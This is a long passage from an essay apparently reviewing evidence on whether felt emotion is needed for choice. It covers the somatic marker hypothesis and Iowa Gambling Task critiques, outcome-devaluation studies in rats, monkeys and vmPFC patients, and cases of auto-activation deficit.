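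In 1996 the group recorded skin conductance during the game in 12 healthy people and seven patients whose frontal damage included the vmPFC. Everyone's skin responded to wins and losses. After some experience of the game, the healthy players also began to respond in the few seconds before they took a card, and more strongly when about to choose a bad deck. The patients never developed these anticipatory responses. Damasio interpreted the healthy players' anticipatory responses as somatic markers. He considered the alternative that players first work out which decks are bad and sweat because they know it, but thought it less likely, partly because of an experiment his group was about to publish.

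### Choosing well before knowing why

In that experiment, published in 1997, ten healthy people and six patients played the game. The researchers interrupted them at intervals to ask what they knew and felt about it, and sorted the answers into stages. Healthy players began to have hunches at about the 50th card, and by about the 80th most could explain which decks were bad and why. But they had started to favour the good decks, and apparently to sweat before choosing the bad ones, before they had any hunch. Three of the ten never could explain the game but still played normally. Three of the six patients could explain it and still chose badly.

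If the result is right, something other than conscious knowledge guided the healthy players' early choices, and the skin responses were the obvious candidate. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the original questions had been too vague, so they repeated the experiment with healthy people. One group answered the original questions, and their answers fitted the Iowa findings. The other group rated each deck and estimated what it paid. These players knew far more, and earlier. By the 50th card, at least 80% could identify the $50 decks as the good ones on every measure the researchers used.

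In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that the hypothesis had always been about whether an emotional signal helps players act on what they know, not about how much they know. A player can have both the signal and the knowledge. They pointed to the patients who had worked out the game but kept losing, and asked why those patients had no skin responses if knowledge produces them.

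Maia and McClelland (2005) suggested that the vmPFC, which contains nearly a dozen distinct areas, may send one set of signals to the body and another to the regions that select actions. An injury could destroy both, so that patients stop sweating and start choosing badly without either change causing the other. They also noted that in the 1997 data, the difference in skin response between good and bad decks was not statistically significant before the hunch stage, a weakness that the Iowa group's conclusion had obscured.

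Their own study had not measured skin conductance, so bodily signals could still have come before knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, repeated it with skin conductance measurements on 32 people, mostly postgraduates, who played for real money. Most players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards. Before that point, they did not choose significantly more often from the good decks, and their skin conductance before a choice did not differ between good and bad decks. The five players who never showed such knowledge kept choosing more or less at random.

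The players gave nearly every deck a negative rating, and many misjudged whether a deck made or lost money overall. But they rated C and D as less bad than A and B, which was enough to choose the better decks. This fits the ranking claim fairly well, although the ratings are only reports, and the process that produced them may involve affect.

These results fit poorly with the theory as researchers now often state it. A recent review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, describes emotion as coming before explicit knowledge and contributing to it. Fernie and Tunney's study was small, though, and might have missed a weak signal. Asking players to assess the decks every ten cards may also prompt reasoning they wouldn't otherwise do, as *Performance Under Stress*, an eye-tracking study of the task, acknowledges. Fernie and Tunney did find one early bodily difference among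 players who later showed knowledge of the decks. Even before that knowledge appeared, penalties from the bad decks produced larger skin responses than penalties from the good decks. The bad decks' penalties were larger, so this difference is unsurprising, but it leaves open the possibility that feeling a loss helps people learn.

Some evidence also suggests that people can learn the game without being able to explain it. Fernie and Tunney cite a study in which patients with amnesia learned to choose the good decks, provided that the result quickly followed the choice. They learned this without much help from conscious memory. A somatic marker could have guided them, but it could equally have been a bare tendency to reach for one deck and avoid another, of the kind that Hayden and Niv think people learn directly.

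### What the skin responses measure

Skin conductance rises with arousal of any kind, pleasant or unpleasant. The bad decks carry both the largest wins and the largest losses, so players might sweat before choosing them only because more money is at stake. Colombetti describes how Tomb and colleagues tested this idea in 2002 by giving the good decks the larger sums. Every ten cards from the good decks brought $2,250 in wins and $1,500 in losses, compared with $250 in wins and $1,000 in losses from the bad decks. Healthy players now had stronger anticipatory responses before the *good* decks.

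A defender can reply that the theory allows for positive markers, and that a strong response before a good deck may be one. This is a fair reply, but if a strong response can mean either "good" or "bad", skin conductance can't show which way a marker pushed the player, and the original finding no longer shows that players received a warning.

Later studies of healthy people have found smaller effects than the early ones led researchers to expect. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, pooled them in two meta-analyses. Across 15 studies with 1,147 participants, anticipatory skin responses correlated with performance at r = .22 (95% confidence interval .17 to .27), so differences in skin response account for about 5% of the variation in performance. Most of these studies measured how much more strongly a player responded before bad decks than before good ones.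 The correlation doesn't show whether these responses improve performance, because players who understand the game better could both choose better and sweat more at the prospect of a bad deck.

The second analysis tested the more basic prediction that people respond more before choosing from bad decks than from good ones. Across eight studies with 678 participants, the correlation was r = .10 (.04 to .16), or about 1% of the variation. Two studies with 12 participants each reported very large effects (.73 and .77), while the largest study, with 445, found .09. The pattern of results also suggested that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, in which case the true correlation is even smaller.

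A weak average effect could hide a strong one in people who play well. Jenkinson, Baker and colleagues tested this in 41 healthy players in *Does autonomic arousal distinguish good and bad decision-making?* and found no robust difference between good and poor performers in either skin conductance or heart rate. They also note that in the Iowa group's own results, between 20% and 37% of healthy people played as badly as the patients, even though they showed skin conductance responses before choosing from the bad decks. The Iowa group suggested that these people were risk-takers who overrode their markers. That may be so, but Jenkinson and colleagues found that the poor performers in their own study were no more impulsive than the others.

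### Removing the early wins

The strongest evidence against Damasio's account of the patients comes from reordering the cards. In the original game, decks A and B look best at first, so a successful player has to form a preference and then reverse it. Perhaps vmPFC damage impairs only the reversal. Fellows and Farah tested this in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that A and B had no early advantage. Maia and McClelland report that patients with vmPFC damage then performed much like healthy people. If the patients' problem were a lack of somatic markers, they should still have struggled, because the decks were as uncertain as before and players still had to learn from wins and losses.

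Bechara and colleagues had already replied to the general suggestion that the patients struggle with reversal. They argued that a person needs a stop signal to abandon a choice that used to pay, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They added that many vmPFC patients do very well on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. The patients also leave a bad deck after a loss, as other players do, but they return to it sooner and more often, as if the latest result counted for more than the whole record.

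The point about card sorting is weak. Maia and McClelland observe that the test requires people to switch from one feature to another, such as from colour to shape, and that this depends on a different part of the frontal lobes. Reversing a preference between two particular options does depend on the vmPFC. The argument about stop signals is better, but it narrows the theory. Markers would help people give up an option that has turned bad, rather than make one option look better than another under uncertainty. Even this has a simpler possible explanation. The vmPFC connects directly to the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions, so its signals don't have to pass through the body. Damage to the parts of the striatum that receive these connections also impairs reversal.

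A failure to reverse an early preference could also explain the patients' poor results in the Iowa group's other version of the game, where the good decks open with the heavier penalties and a player has to overcome a bad first impression. It less easily explains why someone who can say which decks are losing money keeps choosing them. Maia and McClelland remark that healthy players also sometimes choose a deck they believe to be worse, since trying a deck is the only way to find out whether it has changed. That explains an occasional choice from a bad deck, but it hardly explains why the patients in the 1997 study who had worked out the game, of whom there were only three, still played mostly from the bad decks.

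### Deciding with less feedback from the body

A more direct test is to study people whose brains are intact but receive less information from the body. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control functions such as sweating and blood pressure degenerate, so emotional events cause much weaker changes in the body. Colombetti reports that in a 2004 study by Heims and colleagues, patients with this condition did better on the gambling task than healthy people. In 2001, North and O'Carroll found that people with spinal cord injuries, who lose much of the sensation from below the injury, performed normally on the same task.

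These results are strong evidence that choosing well does not require the body loop, but much weaker evidence against the theory as a whole, as both research teams acknowledged. Someone with a spinal injury still gets bodily feedback from the face and from hormones in the blood. Even if every route from the body failed, the "as if" loop could still simulate that feedback in the brain.

But bringing in the simulation weakens what made Damasio's theory distinctive, which was that it gave the body a part in decisions. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a recent review, calls the theory a weakened form of the James–Lange theory, the 19th-century view that an emotion is the perception of changes in one's own body. If the brain can represent an option as bad without input from the body, it is unclear what a simulated stomach-ache adds to a plain signal that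 the option is bad. An unfelt signal of this sort might still be functional valence, or it might only be an entry in a ranking. We can't determine which from the gambling task experiments.

### Two hypotheses under one name

Colombetti argues that part of the trouble lies in the theory itself, because Damasio and his colleagues describe EVR in two incompatible ways. Sometimes they describe him as unable to decide, as when he tries to choose a restaurant. At other times he decides readily but disastrously, as when he invested his savings in the partnership. Each description corresponds to a different hypothesis. On the general reading, somatic markers are a person's preferences in bodily form, and without them nobody can choose among options at all. On the long-term reading, markers make people take distant consequences into account, and without them people choose based on what they will get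 immediately.

The gambling task provides no evidence for the general reading, though such evidence would bear directly on whether human choice requires functional valence. Patients with vmPFC damage have clear preferences in the game and act on them card after card, although they prefer the bad decks. They still have skin responses to wins and losses after each card, but those responses don't seem necessary for preferences, because people with damage to the amygdala on both sides lack them and also choose steadily from the bad decks. A defender of the general reading can still attribute these preferences to some other bodily signal, or a simulated one. Colombetti thinks this makes the reading almost impossible to disprove, since Damasio counts changes in the gut, muscles, glands and blood as markers, along with the brain's representations of them, accurate or not.

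Colombetti shows that the task is no better suited to the long-term reading, although it looks as if it should be and the Iowa group assumes so when it talks of myopia. A player who cared only about the next card, and estimated its worth from the results so far, would favour deck B early on. After the $1,250 penalty, the average card from B has lost money, and before long the average card from A has too, while cards from C and D have gained $25 each on average. The player would therefore switch to the good decks, as healthy people do, without considering the long term. A better test would offer a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, and check whether anticipatory responses come only before the patient choices.

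The long-term reading would support a narrower conclusion than people often draw from Damasio's work. If markers matter only for distant consequences, people can make choices about immediate ones without them. But those choices could still involve affect. The patients in the gambling studies still responded to losing money, and pleasure may well draw them to a $100 win. Because vmPFC damage doesn't eliminate affect, these patients can't show what a person without affect could do.

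### Before deliberation, or after it

Linquist and Bartol distinguish five stages of a decision at which a marker might act: noticing that there is something to decide, coming up with options, thinking them through, evaluating them, and carrying out the choice. In his writings, Damasio assigns markers to every one of these stages at some point. He sometimes describes markers as necessary and sometimes as only helpful, and he credits them with making decisions faster, more accurate, or both. Linquist and Bartol count 38 possible hypotheses.

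They think the evidence points to a problem at the two ends of the process. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested EVR on the middle stages more or less separately, and he did remarkably well. Asked how to persuade a friend to watch a different television programme, he produced more ideas than healthy people did. He also foresaw more consequences than they did of keeping money that a bank teller had overpaid. In planning how to make friends in a new neighbourhood, he stuck to relevant steps better than most. He resolved moral dilemmas at a normal adult level. If his injury had destroyed his ability to generate options or think through their consequences, he should have failed several of these tests.

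He may have had trouble noticing when he had a decision to make. Linquist and Bartol illustrate this with a girl whose mother scolds her for running into the road after a ball. The next time a ball rolls away, the memory of the scolding makes her stop at the kerb. The marker interrupts the game so that she can look, but it doesn't determine whether she crosses. In the laboratory, an examiner tells the patient that there is a problem to solve, so he doesn't need such interruptions. Outside it, a man who never gets them might sign a partnership agreement without treating it as a decision.

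The trouble may instead have been in acting on a decision after making it. The original report on EVR describes a man who woke up with nothing to propel him to wash and eat, let alone go to work. Such a man could choose a restaurant, then fail to go in and start deliberating again in the car park. Dunn and colleagues also suggest that vmPFC patients may know about bad outcomes but not care enough to avoid them.

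For the middle stages, the case is stronger for generating and thinking through options than for evaluating them. In Saver and Damasio's tests, EVR mostly had to say what someone could do or what would happen. In the moral dilemmas, he judged other people's conduct and never had to say what he wanted for himself. Colombetti raises the possibility that vmPFC patients can work out what a person ought to do but fail to apply it to themselves. Such a patient would pass all these tests even if he could not properly evaluate his own options. The evidence also comes from a single patient, and reports of his behavior disagree. According to a 1985 article, he answered moral dilemmas without hesitation, but according to the 1991 article, the examiners had to prompt him to choose.

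The gambling task can't distinguish between these possibilities. The experimenter announces every decision, supplies the four options and waits until the player takes a card, so the task wouldn't reveal that a patient fails to notice decisions or to get started on them. The task also doesn't test evaluation in the way the definition of goal-directed choice requires. Players have to learn which decks lead to money, but the value of money stays the same throughout. A devaluation test is needed to find out whether patients can still revise the value they place on an outcome.

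## How brain damage affects the revaluing of outcomes

Psychologists developed the devaluation test on rats. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first version that used illness, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then repeatedly fed one group pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until they ate fewer pellets. A comparison group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. All the rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. The rats that had fallen ill after eating pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

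The test works because the lever delivers no pellets. If pellets arrived, a rat acting from habit, which has learned only that pressing is worth doing, could learn to stop by pressing, getting a pellet and finding it disgusting. A rat that presses less from the start, without any pellets, must therefore be combining what it knows about the lever's outcome with that outcome's current value. Shea (2008) treats this immediate sensitivity to the change in value as the signature of goal-directed control.

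### What a rat has to taste first

Dickinson and Balleine then asked how a rat learns that sugar is worth less. Falling ill might be enough, if the taste of sugar becomes a warning of nausea. Alternatively, the rat might have to taste the sugar again and learn from its own disgust. In 1991 they trained thirsty rats in a single session to press for a sugar solution, and made them ill once, straight afterwards. Only the rats that tasted the sugar again before the test pressed less. This suggests that the rats did not discover their disgust for the sugar until they tasted it again.

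The same happens when the animal's needs change. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) gave 32 rats a flavoured, sugary drink, half when thirsty and half when they had drunk all the water they wanted. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Before the test, half of each group could drink water freely. The table gives their lever presses in the test, when no drink arrived, as a percentage of their presses in the last training session.

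| | Thirsty at the test | Not thirsty at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Had tasted the drink when thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| Had tasted the drink when not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

With eight rats in each group, the figures are noisy, and the only reliable difference is between the 40% and the rest. Rats that lost their thirst pressed less only if they had already tasted the drink when not thirsty. In a further experiment, rats earned one drink by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain, and had tasted only one of the drinks when not thirsty. When they were no longer thirsty, they cut back on the action that had earned that drink, so the effect wasn't a general loss of energy. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues report the same pattern for hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*.

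Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, and it is the best animal evidence that affect sets the value of goals. A rat does not press less as soon as it has drunk enough, as it would if it worked out the drink's value from its need for water. The need seems to change how the drink tastes, and the rat learns a new value from its reaction to the taste. That reaction plays much of the role of pleasure or displeasure, although nobody knows whether the rat feels it.

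However, this evidence concerns how a goal gets its value, not what happens when the animal chooses. The rats in the bottom row of the table tasted the drink before they ever pressed the lever, so they may have chosen by recalling a stored value, without any fresh reaction. This is awkward for Carruthers, who thinks that animals imagine an outcome and appraise it according to the body's present state. The rats that scored 107% were not thirsty, so such an appraisal should have put them off the drink. He could reply that appraisal also draws on past experience, and that these rats had never had the drink when they were not thirsty. But then the earlier taste would explain most of their choice.

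Animals also don't always need to taste a food again before they work less for it. Rescorla found in the 1990s that a single pairing of the food with illness was enough in rats. Balleine and colleagues think the results conflict because they depend on where the action falls in a sequence. In their earlier experiments, rats pressed a lever and then pushed a panel to reach the food, and they pushed the panel less as soon as the food lost its value. To test the idea, they trained rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar and then made them ill. The next day the rats performed the second action less, but not the first. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again also performed the first action less.

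Balleine and colleagues attribute the immediate change to Pavlovian learning, in which things close to a reward come to attract or repel the animal directly. A similar explanation may fit a result by Robinson and Berridge, which the LessWrong post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* contrasts with incentive learning. Robinson and Berridge's rats had learned to avoid a lever that signalled a squirt of intensely salty water. The first time the rats were short of salt, they approached the lever, even though they had never tasted salt in that state. However, the lever only signalled the salt, and pressing it did not deliver any. So affective experience seems necessary for rats to revalue some goals, mainly when the action is a step or more away from the reward.

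### Six patients and two vending machines

*Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* (Reber, Feinstein and colleagues, 2017) adapted the test for six people with vmPFC damage, a group with temporal lobe damage and a healthy group. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) describes the procedure. Participants learned that pressing one key brought capsules of a sweet food from a vending machine and another key brought a savoury food from a second machine. The researchers had chosen foods that each person liked about equally. Participants then pressed as much as they wanted, to collect food for later. The researchers next gave them a bowl of one of the foods and told them to eat as much as they could. Finally, they returned to the keys, knowing that they would eat whatever they collected.

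The healthy people and the patients with temporal-lobe damage pressed less often for the food they had eaten their fill of, but the patients with vmPFC damage pressed for it as often as before.

The patients had learned which key brought which food as well as other people had. After the meal, they also rated the food as less desirable, by a normal amount. A patient could therefore report no longer wanting the savoury food but keep collecting it. This is hard to explain as a loss of feeling. The patients could still revise the food's value, but the revised value seems to have had no effect on which key they pressed.

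A defender of the felt-valence claim could reply that the patients may have rated the food low because they knew they ought to want it less after eating a whole bowl. Even if the ratings were sincere, the patients may have felt displeasure when asked about the food but not while deciding which key to press, which is when Carruthers's theory requires it. Both replies are hard to rule out because the researchers collected ratings before and after the meal. The ranking claim fits the result without these extra assumptions, because it requires an ordering that guides action, and the patients' ordering did not guide theirs.

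Manohar and Akam worry instead that the vending machines, unlike the lever in the rat experiments, kept delivering capsules during the final phase. Healthy participants could have pressed a key, seen an unwanted capsule drop and learned to press the other one. If they did, the patients may simply have been slow to change a previously rewarded response, the same problem that reordering the gambling decks revealed. Manohar and Akam suggest withholding the food until after the test and adding a comparison in which one key stops delivering food altogether.

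Animal studies reduce this worry but don't remove it. Panayi and Killcross, in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, report that in rats different parts of this region are responsible for failures of devaluation and reversal, so the two problems can occur separately. Monkeys also receive food during their version of the test, but Baxter, Gaffan and colleagues (2009), in *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task*, found that monkeys were as likely to choose the devalued food at the end of a session as at the beginning. The healthy monkeys' advantage therefore didn't come from learning during the test.

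### Updating a value and using it

A permanent injury is present throughout the experiment, so it can't show when the missing tissue was needed. In *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by using a drug to temporarily silence small areas of the orbitofrontal cortex in five macaques. The monkeys had learned which of many pictures on a touchscreen earned one food, such as peanuts, and which earned another, such as M&Ms. They ate their fill of one food and then chose between pictures for the two foods. When injected with salt water instead of the drug, they switched to pictures for the food they hadn't just eaten.

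When the researchers silenced area 13, towards the back, before the meal, the monkeys shifted their choices much less. Silencing it after the meal had no effect. Silencing area 11, about 5 mm further forward, reduced this shift only when done after the meal. Murray and colleagues conclude that area 13 updates the value of the food while the monkey is eating, and that area 11 applies the updated value to the choice. Earlier work had shown that the amygdala, like area 13, is necessary during the meal but not afterwards.

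Silencing area 11 before the meal did not disrupt the choices that followed, which is puzzling because the researchers expected the drug to keep working through them. Perhaps it had weakened by then. The effect of silencing area 13 only before the meal doesn't depend on whether the drug had weakened, and it is the better evidence that updating and choosing are separate.

The researchers also offered three of the monkeys the two foods themselves instead of pictures, and the monkeys took the one they weren't full of, whichever brain area was silenced. A monkey with area 13 silenced could therefore prefer the other food after filling up on peanuts, yet still choose the pictures that earned peanuts. Its reaction to the food had changed without changing the value it gave to the pictures. This resembles the case of the thirsty rats that had fallen ill but not yet tasted sugar again. It suggests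 that an affective reaction, if that is what this is, changes a goal only when something records it.

Recording an outcome's new value need not involve feeling. Rolls (2025), in *Reward specific satiety and motivation*, proposes that the connections carrying signals about a food to value neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex adapt as the animal eats it, so the neurons respond less to that food in particular. A computer simulation of such neurons reproduces the effect. This mechanism could explain how the brain lowers a food's value, and it doesn't require pleasure, though someone who thinks pleasure is the activity of those neurons could also accept it.

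Baxter and colleagues tested whether damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes has the same effect. They removed the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies further to the side, from some monkeys and compared them with others that had lost the orbital cortex. In one task, a monkey earned a pellet by choosing four pictures of one kind in a row, and could then earn a second pellet by choosing a single picture of another kind. Monkeys with ventrolateral damage chose the second kind too early, and often failed to choose it when it would have earned a pellet, but they switched away from a devalued food normally. Monkeys with orbital damage followed the pattern but kept choosing the devalued food.

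This contrast makes it unlikely that the orbital damage caused a general difficulty with rules or with holding back a response. But only three monkeys from each group contributed to the devaluation comparison. The monkeys had also learned the pattern before surgery but were given the devaluation task only afterwards, which might have made the pattern easier to retain.

The six patients and the monkeys with area 11 silenced both seemed to have an up-to-date value that they failed to use, but the anatomical cause may differ. Murray and colleagues cite evidence that monkeys need areas 11 and 13 for devaluation but not area 14, which is nearer the midline. Area 14 is part of the vmPFC as Manohar and Akam define it. Human injuries don't stop at these boundaries, so the patients may have failed because their damage extended into neighbouring orbital areas. Alternatively, the human brain may divide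 these functions among its areas differently.

### When damage improves choices

*Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) describes MJ, a 59-year-old man with vmPFC damage who chose better than people without such damage. If the vmPFC only supplied the right values, losing it should always make choices worse. MJ's damage, on both sides of the brain, came from an assault 29 years earlier. He could take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu, much like EVR, and he sometimes lost his temper for up to an hour over minor things. But he kept a demanding job, and his score on the Iowa Gambling Task was normal.

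MJ, 33 healthy people and 16 people with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex (17 in the article's abstract) played a betting game. On each of up to 160 turns, players chose red or blue and then staked between £1 and £20 of play winnings on the choice. Each colour won either 70% or 30% of the time, and its odds could change every 8 or 16 turns. The two colours varied independently, so sometimes both were good bets and sometimes neither was. A player who was sure red was better than blue might still do well to bet only £1.

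MJ won £114, more than anyone else. The healthy players averaged about £14 and the patients with one-sided damage about £8. He didn't choose winning colours significantly more often than healthy players, and his bets were no larger than those of the other patients. He won more because he bet high when his choice was likely to win. Healthy players' bets depended too much on their previous bet and on how good the rejected colour was. MJ's bets depended less on his previous bet, but just as much on the rejected colour.

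The patients with one-sided damage bet more rationally, in that both biases were weaker, but they won no more than healthy players. The large gain was therefore seen in only one man, MJ. His injury was a blow to the head, which can cause scattered damage too fine for a scan to show, and he had had decades to adapt to it. Manohar and colleagues suggest that people like him may lack emotional influences that bias other people's decisions, but they say this remains to be established. MJ's anger and his normal ratings of surprise show that he hadn't lost emotion in general.

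A second improvement is in knowing when to give up. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) had people fill fishing nets with octopus, crab or fish. A net could hold only one kind of catch and earned a reward only when full, so anyone who switched had to empty it and start again. The quantities on offer changed from turn to turn. They compared each decision with that of a computer model that simulated many possible futures to estimate which catch would fill the net fastest. Thirty healthy volunteers stuck with their catch for too long, and this tendency grew as the net filled.

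The researchers then tested 23 people (26 in the abstract) with damage in various parts of the brain. Only damage to the vmPFC, which five patients had, was associated with less of this excess persistence. These five needed about three-quarters of a turn fewer to fill a net than the other patients. They were also slightly faster than healthy people their age, but that difference could be due to chance. They weren't choosing more randomly, and the planning model described their decisions better than simpler rules did. They could still pursue a goal over many turns and compare it with the alternatives.

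Holton and colleagues attribute the persistence to attention. Between decisions, healthy volunteers briefly saw symbols for the three catches and had to remember where each had appeared. They were more accurate for the catch they were collecting, and people with a larger advantage for that catch tended to persist more (a correlation of .50, with a 95% confidence interval of .17 to .73). People with stronger vmPFC activity related to their progress had a larger memory advantage and persisted more. As the net filled, better offers of other catches also lost their influence faster than bad news about the current one did. Attention is therefore a plausible explanation for the patients' results, but the evidence linking it to persistence comes from healthy people.

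### What the patients had lost

Reber's patients stuck with a food they no longer wanted, whereas Holton's patients gave up a catch more readily than other people did. Both groups had vmPFC damage, so a general tendency to persist can't explain both results. One difference is that the fishing game showed every offer on the screen before the choice, while Reber's patients had to remember which food a key would deliver and combine that with how full they were. Murray's monkeys had the same difficulty with pictures but none with visible food.

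Manohar and colleagues suggest another way to connect the findings, in which the vmPFC lets context influence a choice. The size of the last bet is context that a player should ignore, and so, in a sense, is a nearly full net when something much better is on offer. But a diner should take into account being full of a food. Losing the influence of context would therefore help in the first two cases and harm in the third. The idea is attractive, but it is loose enough to fit many results, and it doesn't explain why only one of the two biases was reduced in MJ.

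None of these results is good evidence that the damage removed feeling. In Reber's study the ratings changed normally, and MJ was clearly capable of anger. The patients also kept some stored values. MJ learned the odds of the two colours as well as other people did. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, asked patients to choose repeatedly among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. Their choices varied more between occasions than other people's did, but their preferences weren't circular, which suggests that they still ranked the options, though less consistently.

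That leaves updating, attention and the step from a value to an action, and we can't tell from lesions which of these is impaired. Suppose the vmPFC helps to evoke feelings about imagined outcomes, keeps attention on what matters for the current goal and passes values to the regions that select actions. An injury would disrupt all three at once. If a patient then failed the devaluation test, the failure would look the same whichever disruption caused it. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, conclude from several decades of cases that the region has a critical role in various aspects of cognition, emotion and behaviour, which supports the possibility that one injury disrupts several functions.

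MJ's damage was also in a different place from the one-sided injuries in the same study. His was mainly in areas 11 and 14, while theirs centred on a point two to three centimetres higher and further back. Differences between him and those patients could therefore come from the location of the damage as well as from its being on both sides. An injury can also cut nerve fibres that pass through a region on their way elsewhere, and Manohar and Akam think this might cause the failure to devalue. Nobody gave MJ the vending machine test, which could have shown whether someone with damage to area 11 on both sides would stop collecting a food he was tired of.

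Silencing a brain area for an hour avoids some of these problems, but the monkeys can't report their feelings, and the patients who can report them have permanent injuries. The most useful test of the felt-valence claim would measure people's feelings as they chose, with the devalued option in front of them. It would be especially informative in patients like Reber's, who kept working for something they said they no longer wanted. The reward may have kept influencing their actions after it lost its appeal.

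## How action gets started, and the difference between wanting and liking

People with damage to the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex that help to select and start actions, can have the opposite problem to Reber's patients. They can tell that something is worth having and still do nothing to get it. The damage is usually on both sides of the brain. Neurologists call the condition auto-activation deficit, psychic akinesia, athymhormia or loss of psychic self-activation. LD, the kitchen aide who survived a heroin overdose, had it.

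*Empty mind* (Baars, 2002) retells several cases from the French neurologists Laplane and Dubois. One man spent 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin, until his son told him to move. A businessman who suffered brain damage after a wasp sting did almost nothing all day, but could play high-level bridge when someone prompted him. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 19-year-old woman whose parents found her badly sunburnt on a beach. She had lain down under an umbrella and stayed there as its shadow moved away. It is hard to tell whether the heat did not feel unpleasant to her or felt unpleasant but did not move her to act.

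These patients are not paralysed. They don't seem to be depressed either, because they report no sadness and often no thoughts at all, whereas depressed people brood on negative thoughts. Habib followed a 60-year-old professor for more than seven years after he had small strokes in the basal ganglia on both sides of his brain. The professor used to start work at three in the morning, but now he sat silently in front of his neurologist until he heard a question, which he answered briefly and appropriately. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking about nothing. His memory was intact and his general intelligence was high, but he did very badly on a card-sorting test.

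Clinicians distinguish several degrees of lost motivation. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* ranks apathy as the mildest, followed by abulia and then akinetic mutism. A person with akinetic mutism is awake but can't voluntarily begin to move or speak. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* (Levy and Dubois, 2006) treats auto-activation deficit as the most severe form of apathy, and attributes other forms to trouble with planning or with linking emotion to behaviour. This division may not suit every illness, since *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* (Del-Monte, Bayard and colleagues, 2017) found little evidence for a separate auto-activation form in Parkinson's.

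### LD's recovery

LD woke from a 15-day coma without any drive. He told his doctors that he might have feelings if something exceptionally intense happened, but the doctors could not provoke any. They tried two psychiatric drugs and levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, a chemical messenger important in motivation. None of the three drugs made a noticeable difference.

Three years after the overdose, LD had partly recovered. He chose films to watch, shopped regularly, felt more emotion and had started dreaming again. Riveros and colleagues report that his ratings for loss of drive and emotional indifference both improved by about 75% between the 15th and 36th months. His thinking improved much less, based on a selection of his test results.

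| Test (typical score) | 4 months | 15 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General mental state (28) | 16 | 22 | 20 |
| Non-verbal reasoning (100) | not tested | 99 | 92 |
| Words recalled without cues (39) | not tested | 15 | 13 |
| Words found for a given letter (16) | not tested | 3 | 9 |
| Digits repeated backwards (5) | 3 | 3 | 4 |

LD still relied on other people to plan anything complicated. Scans showed that the worst damage was in the upper part of the basal ganglia and that most of the ventral striatum, lower down, had survived. Riveros and colleagues think the upper circuits serve thinking and the lower ones motivation. Two other patients they cite fit this pattern. One had damage on both sides to the lower part of the globus pallidus, through which the basal ganglia send much of their output, and had a disorder of behaviour but no trouble planning. The other had damage to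 the upper part and had trouble planning but no loss of self-activation.

The drive to act therefore seems separate from the ability to plan. It is much less clear whether it is also separate from affect, because LD's feelings and drive came back over the same period. The returning feelings may have restored his drive, or he may have felt more because he was doing more. Feelings and drive may also depend on the same tissue.

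### Squeezing harder for money

*Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) tested whether patients with auto-activation deficit have lost the step that turns an expected reward into action. Thirteen patients squeezed a hand grip in two tasks. In one, they had to squeeze with whatever force the experimenters asked for. In the other, they could win various sums of money, and how much they won depended on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance to see how strongly the money affected the patients. Thirteen people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication did the same tasks.

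People with Parkinson's and patients with auto-activation deficit did not differ in how they followed the instructions or in how their skin responded to the money. But only the people with Parkinson's adjusted their grip to the sum at stake. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage in auto-activation deficit disconnects movement from the affective evaluation of rewards.

Skin conductance tracks arousal, so the result shows that the patients reacted to the money, but not that it felt good. The comparison group had Parkinson's disease, which often causes apathy, so patients who match that group may still respond less than healthy people do.

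If the skin responses did reflect affect, then affect alone is not enough to produce action. This does not contradict the felt-valence claim, which holds only that feeling is necessary.

An instruction worked when money didn't, which is also puzzling. Someone with Shenhav's view could say that an instruction motivates through affect too, because ignoring a doctor is uncomfortable. Alternatively, an instruction may reach the motor system by a route that bypasses reward. Habib's professor said of his daily life, "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm." If we take him at his word, he acted without positive feeling. But some of what he did may have been habit, since he described his occasional teaching as routine, and he may have done other things to avoid the discomfort of neglecting a duty.

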